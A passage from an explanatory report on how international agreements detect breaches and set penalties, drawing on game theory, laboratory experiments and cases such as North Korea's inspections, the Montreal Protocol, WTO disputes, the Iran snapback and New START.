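The board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to meet its obligations. The vote was 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, according to a United Nations account. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. In 1993 and 1994 it allowed inspectors to do only limited work, according to the IAEA.

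North Korea accused Blix of acting too soon. In a conference paper in the records of the United Nations (1995), it said that he had demanded the special inspection the day after his inspectors returned to Vienna, before they had begun to recalculate their results. It also said that solution from a basic plutonium experiment had gone into the waste tank, and that it had explained this to him in May 1992.

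The last complaint has some force if that recalculation could have removed the inconsistencies. But the agency had spent seven months on the case by then, and its doubts rested on comparisons between the plutonium, the waste and North Korea's declared fuel history, so an error in one measurement was less likely to explain all the inconsistencies. The evidence was good enough to show that the declaration needed a better explanation, but not how much plutonium the declaration had left out, which was why access to the waste mattered.

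The board based its finding of non-compliance on North Korea's refusal of access, which nobody disputed, so it did not need to prove that the country had diverted plutonium to weapons. It found separately that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. An agreement that makes access an obligation can therefore replace an uncertain question with a much clearer one. But a refusal does not show whether the state was hiding a breach or some unrelated secret. Blix offered to discuss arrangements to protect military secrets, provided that inspectors could take samples.

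North Korea also learned from the long consultation which sites would decide the case. The agency could hardly have kept its findings secret, as the theory of delayed release would recommend, because it needed North Korea's explanations and permission to enter. Once the demand was formal, North Korea's position was much like that of a trader who has lost a case. It would benefit from opening the sites only if continued membership was worth more to it than the harm from whatever the inspectors might find. The last-minute suspension suggests that North Korea valued membership, at least as a bargaining chip, but not enough to open the sites.

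### The inspection that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a more demanding procedure than the one Blix invoked. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The convention's executive council can block an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, so a suspect's allies would need a large majority to protect it.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections. Members also had not used a related procedure, the investigation of alleged use, since the convention entered into force in 1997.

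An enforcement procedure can work without being used. In the law merchant model, nobody ever appeals, because the threat of an appeal keeps everyone honest. But deterrence cannot be the whole explanation for the lack of challenge inspections, since members have had serious suspicions. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, names Syria and Russia as the main compliance concerns. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) discusses Douma, where a gas attack in April 2018 killed about 43 people and injured more than 500. No government requested a challenge inspection even after that attack.

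Governments have used less confrontational procedures instead. Over the past decade the OPCW has sent special missions to countries including Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. It says negotiators designed the two formal procedures for a different security and political environment. A country that has suffered an attack can invite inspectors to take samples at the scene, which requires no access to the suspect's laboratories. Such a mission can identify the chemical but is less likely to find where it was made.

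The victim's condition in the law merchant model suggests another reason, though the OPCW does not give it. A government that requests a challenge inspection has to name its suspect. It may also have to reveal how it learned of the site, and it risks a demand for an inspection in return. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the suspect has moved the evidence, the suspect will look innocent. All 193 members benefit when a violation is exposed, but the government that requests the inspection bears most of these burdens. Under the IAEA's procedure, by contrast, no government had to act as the accuser, because Blix could request the special inspection himself.

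Practical obstacles would also slow an inspection. By the end of May 2025, 51 members had not designated the points of entry that inspectors would use, and 107 had not provided a record of available radio frequencies. Another 20 had given no usable information about visas. The OPCW warns that such gaps could seriously affect its ability to respond promptly, which would give a suspect more time to clean up. The gaps probably result from disuse more than they cause it, since another country's missing radio frequencies would hardly deter a government determined to ask for an inspection.

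The deterrent effect of challenge inspections depends on how likely someone is to request one. If an inspection would expose 60 per cent of hidden violations, but a cheat expects a request only one time in twenty, the procedure adds at most 3 percentage points to the detection rate. The convention's ordinary inspections have a much better record on what states declare, and in 2023 the OPCW confirmed that all declared stockpiles had been destroyed.

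A treaty could remove the need for an accuser by starting a review automatically after a specified signal, but this would trigger many reviews of honest members. With 193 members and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent a year, inspectors would visit about ten innocent countries annually, so the first stage would have to be cheap and cause little embarrassment.

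## Setting penalties and the way back to compliance

If a review confirms a breach, the parties have to decide how severe the penalty is in each period, how long it lasts, who bears the losses it causes and what ends it. Most of the calculations so far used a penalty in which everyone breaches for a fixed number of periods and then complies again. Other penalties can deter breaches more strongly or sacrifice less cooperation.

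### A short, harsh penalty

Parties can sometimes punish each other more harshly than by ordinary mutual breach. In the earlier cartel example, with no production costs and a price of 12 minus the two firms' combined output, each firm earns 18 per period if both restrict output, 16 if they compete normally and 20.25 in a period when it alone cheats. Suppose now that demand is steady and each firm sees what the other produced. Permanent normal competition reduces each firm's profit by only 2 per period, so the threat of it deters cheating only if δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53.

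The firms could instead agree that after any breach each will produce 12 for one period. Either firm's output alone then pushes the price to zero, so both earn nothing. They restrict output again the next period, but if either firm fails to produce its 12, the penalty starts again. The formulas for such "carrot and stick" plans in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application: Implicit Cartels* give a minimum δ of just 1/8 here.

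At δ = 0.3, the two penalties compare as follows.

| Penalty | Total payoff from complying | Total payoff from cheating once |
|---|---|---|
| Normal competition for ever | 25.7 | 27.1 |
| One period at a price of zero | 25.7 | 22.6 |

The short penalty works because the offender must complete it to regain the 18 per period. At the start of the penalty, a firm that complies can expect 7.7 in total. If it resists, it still earns nothing this period, because the other firm's output keeps the price at zero, and it then faces the whole penalty again, so resisting is worth only 0.3 × 7.7 = 2.3.

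The economist Dilip Abreu developed the theory of these penalties in *Extremal equilibria of oligopolistic supergames* (1986). *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005) quotes passages in which he shows that the best two-phase penalty is more severe than permanent competition. Its second phase rewards firms for accepting the first, and is the most cooperative arrangement that the threat of the same penalty can sustain.

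A harsher penalty can partly make up for being shorter. When production is costly, firms that flood the market lose money, and each does so only because holding back would prolong the penalty. A firm can always avoid these losses by producing nothing, which limits how bad the whole penalty can be. A longer price war can reach the same limit with smaller losses per period, and the MIT notes show that the best long war sustains the same cartel output as the best one-period penalty. Flochel and Versaevel (2012) find that if nothing limits the firms' losses, the unique best penalty lasts a single, severe period. A government that could not survive such a period politically would need a milder penalty that lasted longer.

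### Must the penalty fit the breach?

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, calls a set of penalties an optimal penal code if each party's penalty is the worst equilibrium for that party. Each party can face the same penalty for a small breach, a large breach or a refusal to accept an earlier penalty. An agreement between five parties would therefore need only six plans, one for normal times and one penalty for each party. A simple code of this kind can sustain any pattern of behaviour that a more elaborate set of threats can.

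This result relies on perfect monitoring. If every breach is visible and the threat deters, nobody has to carry out the penalty, so an excessive threat does no harm. False alarms can trigger penalties even when everyone complies, so making penalties harsher than deterrence requires does needless harm.

Even then, the best plan may contain only two levels, one cooperative and one harsh. Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti studied cartels that, like Green and Porter's, see only a noisy signal and treat all members alike. Pearce explains in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005) that after each period of the best equilibrium, the firms either restart it or switch to the worst one. They only ever produce two quantities. One range of signals keeps them at the cooperative quantity, and another keeps them at the harsh one.

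Milder penalties for doubtful signals are an inefficient deterrent because they fall too heavily on honest parties. Suppose an instrument gives a "bad" reading 5 per cent of the time when everyone complies and 35 per cent of the time after a breach. It gives a "doubtful" reading 20 per cent of the time when everyone complies and 30 per cent after a breach. Each unit of penalty for a bad reading widens the gap between the expected penalties for cheating and complying by 0.30, and adds 0.05 to an honest party's expected penalty. Each unit for a doubtful reading widens the gap by only 0.10 and adds 0.20 to an honest party's expected penalty. For the same deterrence, penalising doubtful readings therefore burdens honest parties twelve times as much. The parties should make the penalty for a bad reading as severe as they can before they penalise a doubtful one at all. If they still need more deterrence,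 and the signal varies continuously, they should apply the full penalty to a slightly wider range of signals.

Porter's work on trigger prices supports the same conclusion. Among plans with one trigger price and one length of price war, he often found it best never to return to cooperation once a price war began. This makes sense only if honest behaviour rarely sets off the trigger.

### Penalties that both sides would rather drop

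A penalty that hurts everyone gives everyone a reason to cancel it. Suppose A cheats in the standard example and the agreed response is for both parties to breach forever. Each then gets 0 per period, but would get 2 if both returned to compliance. Both would therefore gain by agreeing to drop the penalty, and if A expected B to agree, the threat would not deter A from cheating.

Farrell and Maskin (1989) built this objection into the theory in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of the situations it can lead to is worse for both parties than another. Permanent mutual breach fails this test, as does the flood of output in the cartel example, because both parties would rather go straight back to cooperation.

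In the prisoner's dilemma, a different penalty passes the test. After A cheats, A complies for one period while B breaches. Then both comply.

| Period | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | breaches | complies | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | complies | breaches | −1 | 3 |
| 3 onwards | complies | complies | 2 | 2 |

Cheating raises A's payoff by 1 in period 1 and lowers it by 3 in period 2, so the threat deters A if 3δ ≥ 1. At the start of period 2, accepting the penalty is worth −1 + 2δ/(1 − δ) to A. If A refuses and breaches, it gets 0 now and faces the same penalty next period. A therefore does at least as well by accepting if accepting is worth at least 0, which also requires δ ≥ 1/3. The threat of permanent breach required the same minimum δ. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, credit Eric van Damme with showing that requiring the penalty to be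 renegotiation-proof does not make cooperation harder to sustain in this game.

At δ = 0.9, the penalty leaves A with 17 in total and B with 21. If they dropped it, each would have 20. A would like to drop it, but B would refuse.

This penalty also wastes less. A loses 3 and B gains 1, for a joint loss of 2. In one period of mutual breach, A loses only 2, but the joint loss is 4. Mutual breach therefore destroys three times as much for each unit A loses. The difference matters most when false alarms are common, because the parties then carry out the penalty often.

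The penalty requires signals that show who cheated, and it gives the victim a profit of 1 and so a reason to make false complaints. The victim must also have some use for permission to breach the agreement for a time. Washington would have gained little from permission to exceed a test cap that barely affected its own weapons programme. The offender would then have to compensate the victim another way, by paying money, accepting extra inspections or giving up part of a quota. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers*, show that when parties can pay each other voluntarily, simple carrot-and-stick penalties can achieve every payoff that any equilibrium based on public signals could.

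Outside the prisoner's dilemma, the possibility of renegotiation can limit what the parties can agree to. Farrell and Maskin's condition requires a pair of actions that keeps the offender below its normal payoff, even if it resists, and gives the punisher at least its normal payoff. When two identical firms compete by choosing quantities, they can meet this condition while sharing the full monopoly profit only if each gets more than one ninth of it. When they compete on price, each must get almost a third. A firm with a very small share has too little to lose from any penalty its rival would be willing to impose.

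These results cover two parties. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in one of the proofs and gave a correct proof under slightly more demanding conditions. The prisoner's dilemma example does not depend on that proof, since the arithmetic above is enough to check it. Researchers still have not agreed on a definition of a renegotiation-proof plan. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* describes the subject as a longstanding challenge and proposes a model of the bargaining itself, in which renegotiation-proof outcomes always exist.

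The problem is serious for agreements whose only penalty is that everyone stops complying, which could mean a resumed race to develop AI. The more that penalty would hurt everyone, the more they all gain by calling it off.

### How the penalty ends

In Green and Porter's model, price wars end after a fixed time whatever the firms do. A penalty of fixed length suits parties who cannot tell what the others are doing while it lasts. But the offender cannot shorten it, and so has no reason to dismantle a banned weapon or open a closed site any earlier.

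The alternative is to end the penalty once the offender has done something specific, as in Farrell and Maskin's example, where A must comply while B does not. The offender then controls how long the penalty lasts. The other side must be able to verify the act. Otherwise, an offender that has met the condition may stay under penalty, or one that has not may escape it.

Some parties facing this choice will be innocent. At the start of the penalty, an innocent party has the same future payoffs as a guilty one. At δ = 0.9, it gets 17 by accepting the penalty and 0.9 × 17 = 15.3 by refusing for one period, so it should accept even an unjust penalty. Repeated mistakes will make it less willing to accept, because each one reduces the value of staying in the agreement. If later evidence clears the party, the agreement could reverse the penalty by letting it breach for a period while its accuser complies.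 The party would recover only 1 of the 3 it lost, and the accuser would lose 3, more than the 1 it gained from the mistake.

### Small penalties for first offences

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had governed for generations, along with some that had failed. *Governing the Commons* (1990) sets out eight principles that the lasting arrangements shared. One is graduated sanctions, under which users who break a rule are likely to face a penalty that depends on the seriousness and context of the offence. A first offender usually receives a light penalty, which is the opposite of what penal codes recommend.

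In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official could fine offenders and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for violations. In Japanese villages that Margaret McKean studied, patrols guarded the common land and could settle a minor offence on the spot by demanding cash and sake. For serious offences, a village could ostracise a household or, in the extreme case, banish it.

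Ostrom argued that a small penalty shows an offender that someone noticed and reassures everyone else that they are not alone in obeying the rules. Many of the resource users she studied would comply willingly as long as they believed that most others did, so an occasional lapse called for a reminder. A harsh penalty for a single lapse, say during a drought, could turn a usually reliable neighbour against the arrangement.

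In 2010, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of community resource management and found the principles well supported. This is better evidence for the principles as a group than for graduated penalties alone, because communities with graduated penalties often also have good monitoring and easy ways to settle disputes, and the communities differ in many other ways.

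The villages also had advantages that rival states lack. Neighbours could see much of what each other did, and a single extra cow did little lasting damage. The first penalty was only a bottle of sake, but penalties could rise to exclusion from land that a household needed to live.

### When starting small makes sense

Honest error is one reason to match the penalty to the breach. In the deterrence test, the average loss from false alarms is gp/(q − p), which is proportional to g, the gain from a breach. If a slight breach brings a tenth of the usual gain, a penalty a tenth as large can deter it, and honest parties lose a tenth as much to false alarms about such breaches.

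Punishing a first offence more lightly than an identical second one is harder to justify. Suppose p = 0.05, q = 0.5 and g = 1, and only the suspect bears the penalty. If every bad signal leads to a penalty, the penalty must be 2.2, and an honest party loses 0.11 per period on average. Suppose instead that the first bad signal brings only a ten-period warning, and a second one within that time brings the penalty. The warning deters only by exposing the party to the risk of that penalty, so the penalty must rise to about 7.8, ignoring discounting. An honest party then faces it about once every 70 periods instead of once every 20, but still loses 0.11 per period on average.

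So warnings alone do not reduce what honest parties lose, as long as the plan must deter every first breach. They do make penalties rarer, which helps if each penalty does some harm however small it is, such as causing a diplomatic crisis or risking the agreement's collapse. A warning also gives the suspect time to explain the first signal or fix a fault.

The case for graded penalties is stronger when the parties doubt each other's motives. Suppose that one party in ten cheats persistently and the rest always comply. With the same error rates, the probability that a party with one bad signal is a cheat is 53 per cent. It rises to 92 per cent after two bad signals in a row and 99 per cent after three. If the penalty for a first bad signal were expulsion, nearly half of those expelled would be innocent. A small penalty followed by closer monitoring would keep most of the innocent parties in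 the agreement and still expose the cheats.

Evidence about a single continuing breach can build up in the same way. The parties can start with a penalty that is easy to reverse, such as suspending a minor benefit, and increase it as further readings come in. A penalty that rises over time also gives the offender a reason to stop now. If the first day of a breach brought the full penalty, stopping on the second day would not reduce the offender's penalty. Abreu's codes avoid this problem by restarting the penalty each time the offender resists.

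All of this assumes that the agreement survives the first breach. Suppose a breach brings the usual gain of 1 and also has a 20 per cent chance of giving the cheat a lead worth 10, after which nobody can penalise it. The expected gain is then 3, and a penalty is possible in only 80 per cent of cases. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, the penalty must be about 8.6 instead of 2.2. If the chance of a decisive lead is 50 per cent, the penalty must be 30, which is more than the whole agreement is worth at δ = 0.9 and c = 2. At 90 per cent, a cheat is no more likely to face the penalty than an honest party, so no penalty deters cheating. A warning for the first offence would make matters worse, because the cheat would not need to offend again. Parties in that position have to prevent the breach or detect it before it is complete.

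### What people do in experiments

Laboratory games test whether people behave as these theories assume. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas by computer at Harvard. After each round, the pair had a 7/8 chance of playing another, so δ was 0.875. In most sessions, the computer also had a 1/8 chance of reversing each player's chosen move. Players knew when their own move had been reversed but not when their partner's had, so they couldn't tell whether a hostile move was an accident.

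Cooperating always took 2 points from a player and gave the partner between 3 and 8. Before accounting for errors, g was therefore always 2, while c ranged from 1 to 6. The table gives the results at an error rate of 1/8, from the last four games each person played. "Spared a first defection" is the share of cases in which a player kept cooperating after a partner defected for the first time. "Returned to cooperation" is the share in which a player who had begun to retaliate cooperated again in the next round.

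| c | Cooperation in all rounds | Spared a first defection | Returned to cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 3 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 6 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

(The text of the paper gives 17 per cent instead of 29 for the share who spared a first defection when c was 1. On either figure it is less than half the share in the other games.)

Players were more patient when errors were possible. With c at 6 and no errors, they left 42 per cent of first defections unpunished. With an error rate of 1/16, they left 77 per cent unpunished, and overall cooperation was 82 per cent, about the same as without errors. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was a mistake. In the games where c was at least 2, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones, and the successful strategies did not retaliate after a single defection.

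One of these strategies shows how a warning can deter defection. A player using it cooperates until two rounds in a row contain a defection by either side, and then defects for ever. Without errors, two such players would each gain by defecting once, because a single defection goes unpunished. With errors, a player who defects once risks permanent retaliation, because an accidental defection by either side in the next round would trigger it. Fudenberg and colleagues found that this risk is enough to make the strategy an equilibrium when c is 6. Some other lenient strategies that people used were easier to exploit. For example, someone who defects every other round can take advantage of a player who retaliates only after a partner defects twice in a row.

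Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022), in *It's Payback Time*, reanalysed these data to look for Farrell and Maskin's penalty, in which the offender cooperates while the victim defects once. They estimate that 7 to 17 per cent of players used this strategy, depending on the game. It also fits most of the players whom the original study had classified as copying their partner's last move better than that classification does. The strategy works well despite errors because the pair returns to cooperation as soon as the offender has served the penalty. With c at 6 and an error rate of 1/8, two players using it can expect 38.8 points each, against 19.6 if they retaliate for ever after any defection.

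Bigoni and colleagues also correct Fudenberg and colleagues' claim that constant defection was the only equilibrium when c was 1. If both players use the payback penalty in that game, cooperating yields 6.47 and defecting once yields 6.42, so cooperation is also an equilibrium, though barely. Most players did not find this equilibrium. Even when a better penalty exists, the parties may never agree on it, which is a good reason to write it down in advance.

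In these games, noise could change a player's move, but everyone saw the move that resulted. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2019), Masaki Aoyagi, V. Bhaskar and Guillaume Fréchette varied what players could see. Some pairs saw each other's past moves exactly, some shared a noisy signal, and in others each player had a private noisy signal. Players sustained cooperation in all three settings, but with noisy signals they used more complex strategies and were slower to retaliate. This is encouraging for private monitoring, where the theory is hardest, though the players chose between only two moves.

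Participants behaved more harshly in an experiment modelled on price wars. Rojas, in *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, put 288 students in fixed pairs for 33 rounds. Each chose a high or low output, and demand varied at random. Some students learned the level of demand, so they could work out their partner's choice. Others saw only their own profit, so they couldn't tell whether a low profit came from weak demand or a partner who had cheated.

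Hiding this information cut cooperation sharply. With the first set of payoffs, both students restricted output in 59 per cent of rounds when they could work out each other's choices and in 31 per cent when they could not. With the second set, in which cheating paid less, the figures were 71 and 41 per cent. According to Green and Porter's theory, trigger strategies could not sustain any cooperation under imperfect monitoring with the first set of payoffs, yet both students still restricted output in 31 per cent of those rounds.

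With the second set, a price war of three rounds or more would have been enough to sustain cooperation. Yet Rojas finds that the students' behaviour fits permanent price wars better than temporary ones, though in 33 rounds it is hard to tell a permanent war from a very long one. The students also had one partner for the whole session, while those at Harvard typically played with about ten and could learn from each failed relationship. Two governments are more like Rojas's students, because neither can start again with someone else if their first dispute ends in lasting breach. Their agreement should therefore set out how they return to compliance.

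## How penalties have worked in treaties

In a laboratory game, the partner who was cheated decides whether to retaliate. A treaty may have dozens of members, and any government that cuts off trade or aid to an offender bears the cost itself, while all the members gain if the offender returns to compliance. Each government would therefore rather let another impose the penalty. Four agreements of the past forty years dealt with this problem in different ways, and their records also provide evidence on whether states keep agreements because they fear penalties.

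### The ozone treaty and Russia

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its members to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs once used in refrigerators and spray cans. A case of non-compliance can begin in three ways. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998) allows one member to submit written concerns about another, with evidence. The secretariat, part of the UN Environment Programme, can raise a problem it finds in members' data. A state can also report itself if it concludes that it cannot comply despite its best efforts. A committee of ten members then recommends a response, and the full meeting of the parties decides.

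The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists three possible responses to non-compliance. The first is to help with money, technology, training and data collection. The second is to issue cautions. The last is to suspend rights under the treaty, including rights to trade and to receive funding.

Industrial countries had to stop producing CFCs by the start of 1996. In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine jointly announced that they might not meet their obligations. They were asking for leniency, but the committee treated the announcement as a self-report, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*. The committee therefore opened a case on each country. By then Russia had arguably also broken its duties to report data and pay into the treaty's fund.

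In December 1995 the parties recommended international assistance for Russia but made payment conditional on Russia settling any questions about its data with the committee. They also limited its exports of the chemicals to developing countries and other former Soviet states. Russia objected to these limits, but the parties adopted them. The same meeting dealt with Belarus in *Decision VII/17* and Ukraine in *Decision VII/19*.

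According to a later decision published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, Russia began applying the export controls in July 1996, although some industrial countries still received small quantities from it that year. In 1998 donor governments agreed to pay to close the Russian factories. Russia stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000, five years late.

From 1998 the parties used a standard formula for other former Soviet states in breach, such as Azerbaijan, Latvia and Lithuania. Each state agreed to a timetable for returning to compliance. As long as a state kept to its timetable, the other parties would treat it as a member in good standing and continue its aid. If it fell behind, they might stop its supply of the chemicals. The export limits on Russia were the closest the parties came to a real penalty in these years.

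Aid of this kind works partly as a deterrent. Suppose general compliance is worth 2 per period to a poor state, but breaching would save it 3. Even with perfect monitoring, the state will comply only if its discount factor δ is at least 3/5. If donors add a grant of 2 per period, paid on proof of compliance, the value of general compliance rises to 4 and the net gain from breaching falls to 1, so a δ of 1/5 is enough. The threat to withhold the grant is also credible, because withholding it saves the donors money.

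The Montreal Protocol treats outsiders more harshly than members. Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with states that have not joined, so Russia could not have escaped the export limits by leaving. In 2009 Russia broke this rule by exporting 70.2 tonnes of the substances that had replaced CFCs to a state that had not accepted the relevant amendments. The parties took no action, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIII/27* notes that Russia had already tightened its controls.

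### Retaliation no larger than the harm

At the World Trade Organization (WTO), only the state harmed by a breach imposes the penalty. A panel hears its complaint, and until 2019 the losing side could appeal to a standing court, the Appellate Body. The ruling then took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. If the loser did not comply within a reasonable period, the winner could ask permission to raise its own tariffs against the loser. Arbitrators settled disputes about the amount of retaliation, which could not exceed the harm from the breach.

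The longest test of these rules was a dispute over bananas. The European Union favoured imports from former European colonies, which hurt Latin American growers and the American companies that sold their fruit. The older trade rules let the losing side block a ruling, and the Union blocked two rulings against it in 1993 and 1994. After the WTO replaced those rules in 1995, the Union lost again and could not block the result. The United States wanted to retaliate against $520 million of trade a year, but in 1999 the arbitrators allowed $191.4 million. The Union agreed to change its system in 2001, and the United States lifted its retaliatory tariffs.

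Ecuador won permission to retaliate against $201.6 million of European trade in 2000, but never did. A small country that raises tariffs on a large one makes its own imports more expensive and barely hurts the offender. Leaving the penalty to the victim therefore protects large traders much better than small ones.

One reason for a cap is that a state that could set its own penalty would have an incentive to exaggerate the harm, as the gap between the American request and the award suggests. A cap also limits the damage when a ruling is wrong.

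Another reason is that members may not want to stop every breach. Suppose a tariff costs the trading partner 3. In most years it is worth 1 to the government that imposes it, but in a political emergency it is worth 5. A penalty of 3 prevents the tariff in ordinary years and allows it in the emergency. If the government compensates its partner in cash, the partner loses nothing and the government still gains 2. A penalty of 6 would prevent the tariff in both cases, and a government that foresaw such emergencies might not have joined.

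This argument fits cash compensation better than retaliation. If the partner answers with a tariff that hurts the offender by 3 and brings the partner nothing, the offender is 2 ahead and the partner 3 behind, so together they are worse off than without the breach. Under the rules, compliance is also preferable to either remedy. Still, some governments have treated the penalty as a price. In 2009 arbitrators allowed Brazil to retaliate over American cotton subsidies. The next year the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and it kept most of the subsidies. A final payment of $300 million ended the dispute in 2014.

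WTO penalties do little to deter short breaches, because retaliation generally does not cover harm done before the deadline for compliance. In March 2002 the United States imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on steel. The Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003, and the threat of European Union retaliation led President George W. Bush to remove them the next month, when it was about to take effect. By then American steelmakers had received 21 months of protection, and the United States had faced no retaliatory tariffs.

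The United States came to believe that the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body was exceeding its powers and blocked the appointment of new members. In December 2019 the membership fell below the three needed to hear a case. A government that loses before a panel can now file an appeal that the body cannot hear. This keeps the ruling from taking effect, so the winning government cannot get authorisation to retaliate. Indonesia filed such an appeal in December 2022 after losing a case about its ban on exporting nickel ore.

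More than fifty members have agreed to send appeals against one another to arbitration instead. The European Union also changed its law in 2021 so that it can retaliate when an opponent's appeal leaves a case unresolved. This restored its power to punish, but no arbitrators check its estimate of the harm.

### Sanctions that returned without a vote

The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's enrichment of uranium in exchange for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The threat of new sanctions was unreliable because any one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto them, and Russia or China might well do so.

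Resolution 2231 prevented a veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions on Iran. The Security Council adopted it unanimously, as the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reports. Under the resolution, a party to the Iran nuclear agreement could notify the Council that another party had seriously failed to keep it. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A veto could block only that relief, so Russia and China could no longer use one to protect Iran, and the United States, Britain or France could bring the sanctions back alone. This mechanism, which became known as "snapback", was to expire with the rest of the resolution on 18 October 2025.

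A penalty that any party can trigger requires agreement on who is a party. The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. In August 2020 it tried to use the agreement's snapback provision to restore UN sanctions as well. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members objected that it had given up that right by leaving, and the attempt failed.

Iran began to exceed the agreed limits in 2019. By 2025 it had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. It restricted inspections further after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that June. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their right to do so expired. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington.

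*UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) reports that a resolution to continue the relief received four of the nine votes it needed on 19 September. A week later the Council rejected an extension by nine votes to four, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Both resolutions had too little support to pass, so no member had to use a veto to block them. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

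Russia and China denied that this had any legal effect. They hold that the sanctions ended for good when the resolution expired, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). They could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they could obstruct the bodies that oversee them. A year later the Council's sanctions committee on Iran had still not met, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. Russia and China also rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts meant to investigate evasion. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed the panel's renewal, although eleven Council members voted for it.

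Other governments continue to apply the sanctions. Sputnik's *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026) reports that the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, recommitted itself to doing so in November 2026. But China says there is no penalty, and it buys most of the oil Iran exports, so the size of the penalty depends heavily on China.

The snapback has not restored compliance. The IAEA last put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms, and its inspectors have been unable to verify it since the June 2025 strikes, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring*. In September 2026, more than six months into a war between the United States and Iran, the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years.

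These events are a poor test of how well an automatic penalty deters. The American sanctions had already taken away much of what Iran gained from the agreement, so the UN sanctions had less to add, and the bombing gave Iran a separate reason to hide its uranium. The events are better evidence that even when a treaty removes the vote on whether a penalty begins, each government still decides whether to carry it out. If the members expect a dispute, they can at least appoint the committee and its experts in advance, to serve for as long as the sanctions last.

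### New START without inspections

The New START treaty, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year and required regular exchanges of data about missiles and bombers. Both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them. The United States formally found Russia in breach in January 2023.

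On 21 February 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia said it would still observe the treaty's limits. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid.

The United States responded in stages. In March it declined to hand over its half-yearly data after Russia refused to exchange any. From 1 June it also withheld notices about the location and status of its missiles and launchers, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and stopped supplying data from missile tests. It kept to the warhead limit, still gave notice of missile launches under a separate agreement, and said it would reverse each step if Russia returned to compliance.

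These measures passed the theory of graded penalties' test for a threat that both sides might rather drop, because the United States lost almost nothing by carrying them out. It only stopped giving information that it no longer received. But for the same reason, the measures put little pressure on Moscow, which had already decided it could do without the exchange, and Russia never resumed inspections.

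The restraint preserved the most valuable part of the agreement for another three years, but it became harder to tell whether Russia was keeping its promise. In January 2025 the US State Department reported that Russia had probably stayed close to the limit during 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. Inspectors could have helped determine whether it had.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Washington and Moscow reportedly had a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Moscow proposed keeping the warhead limit for another year and says that Washington never replied (Tuổi Trẻ, *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm*). On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits (Arms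 Control Association, 2026, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

### What high compliance proves

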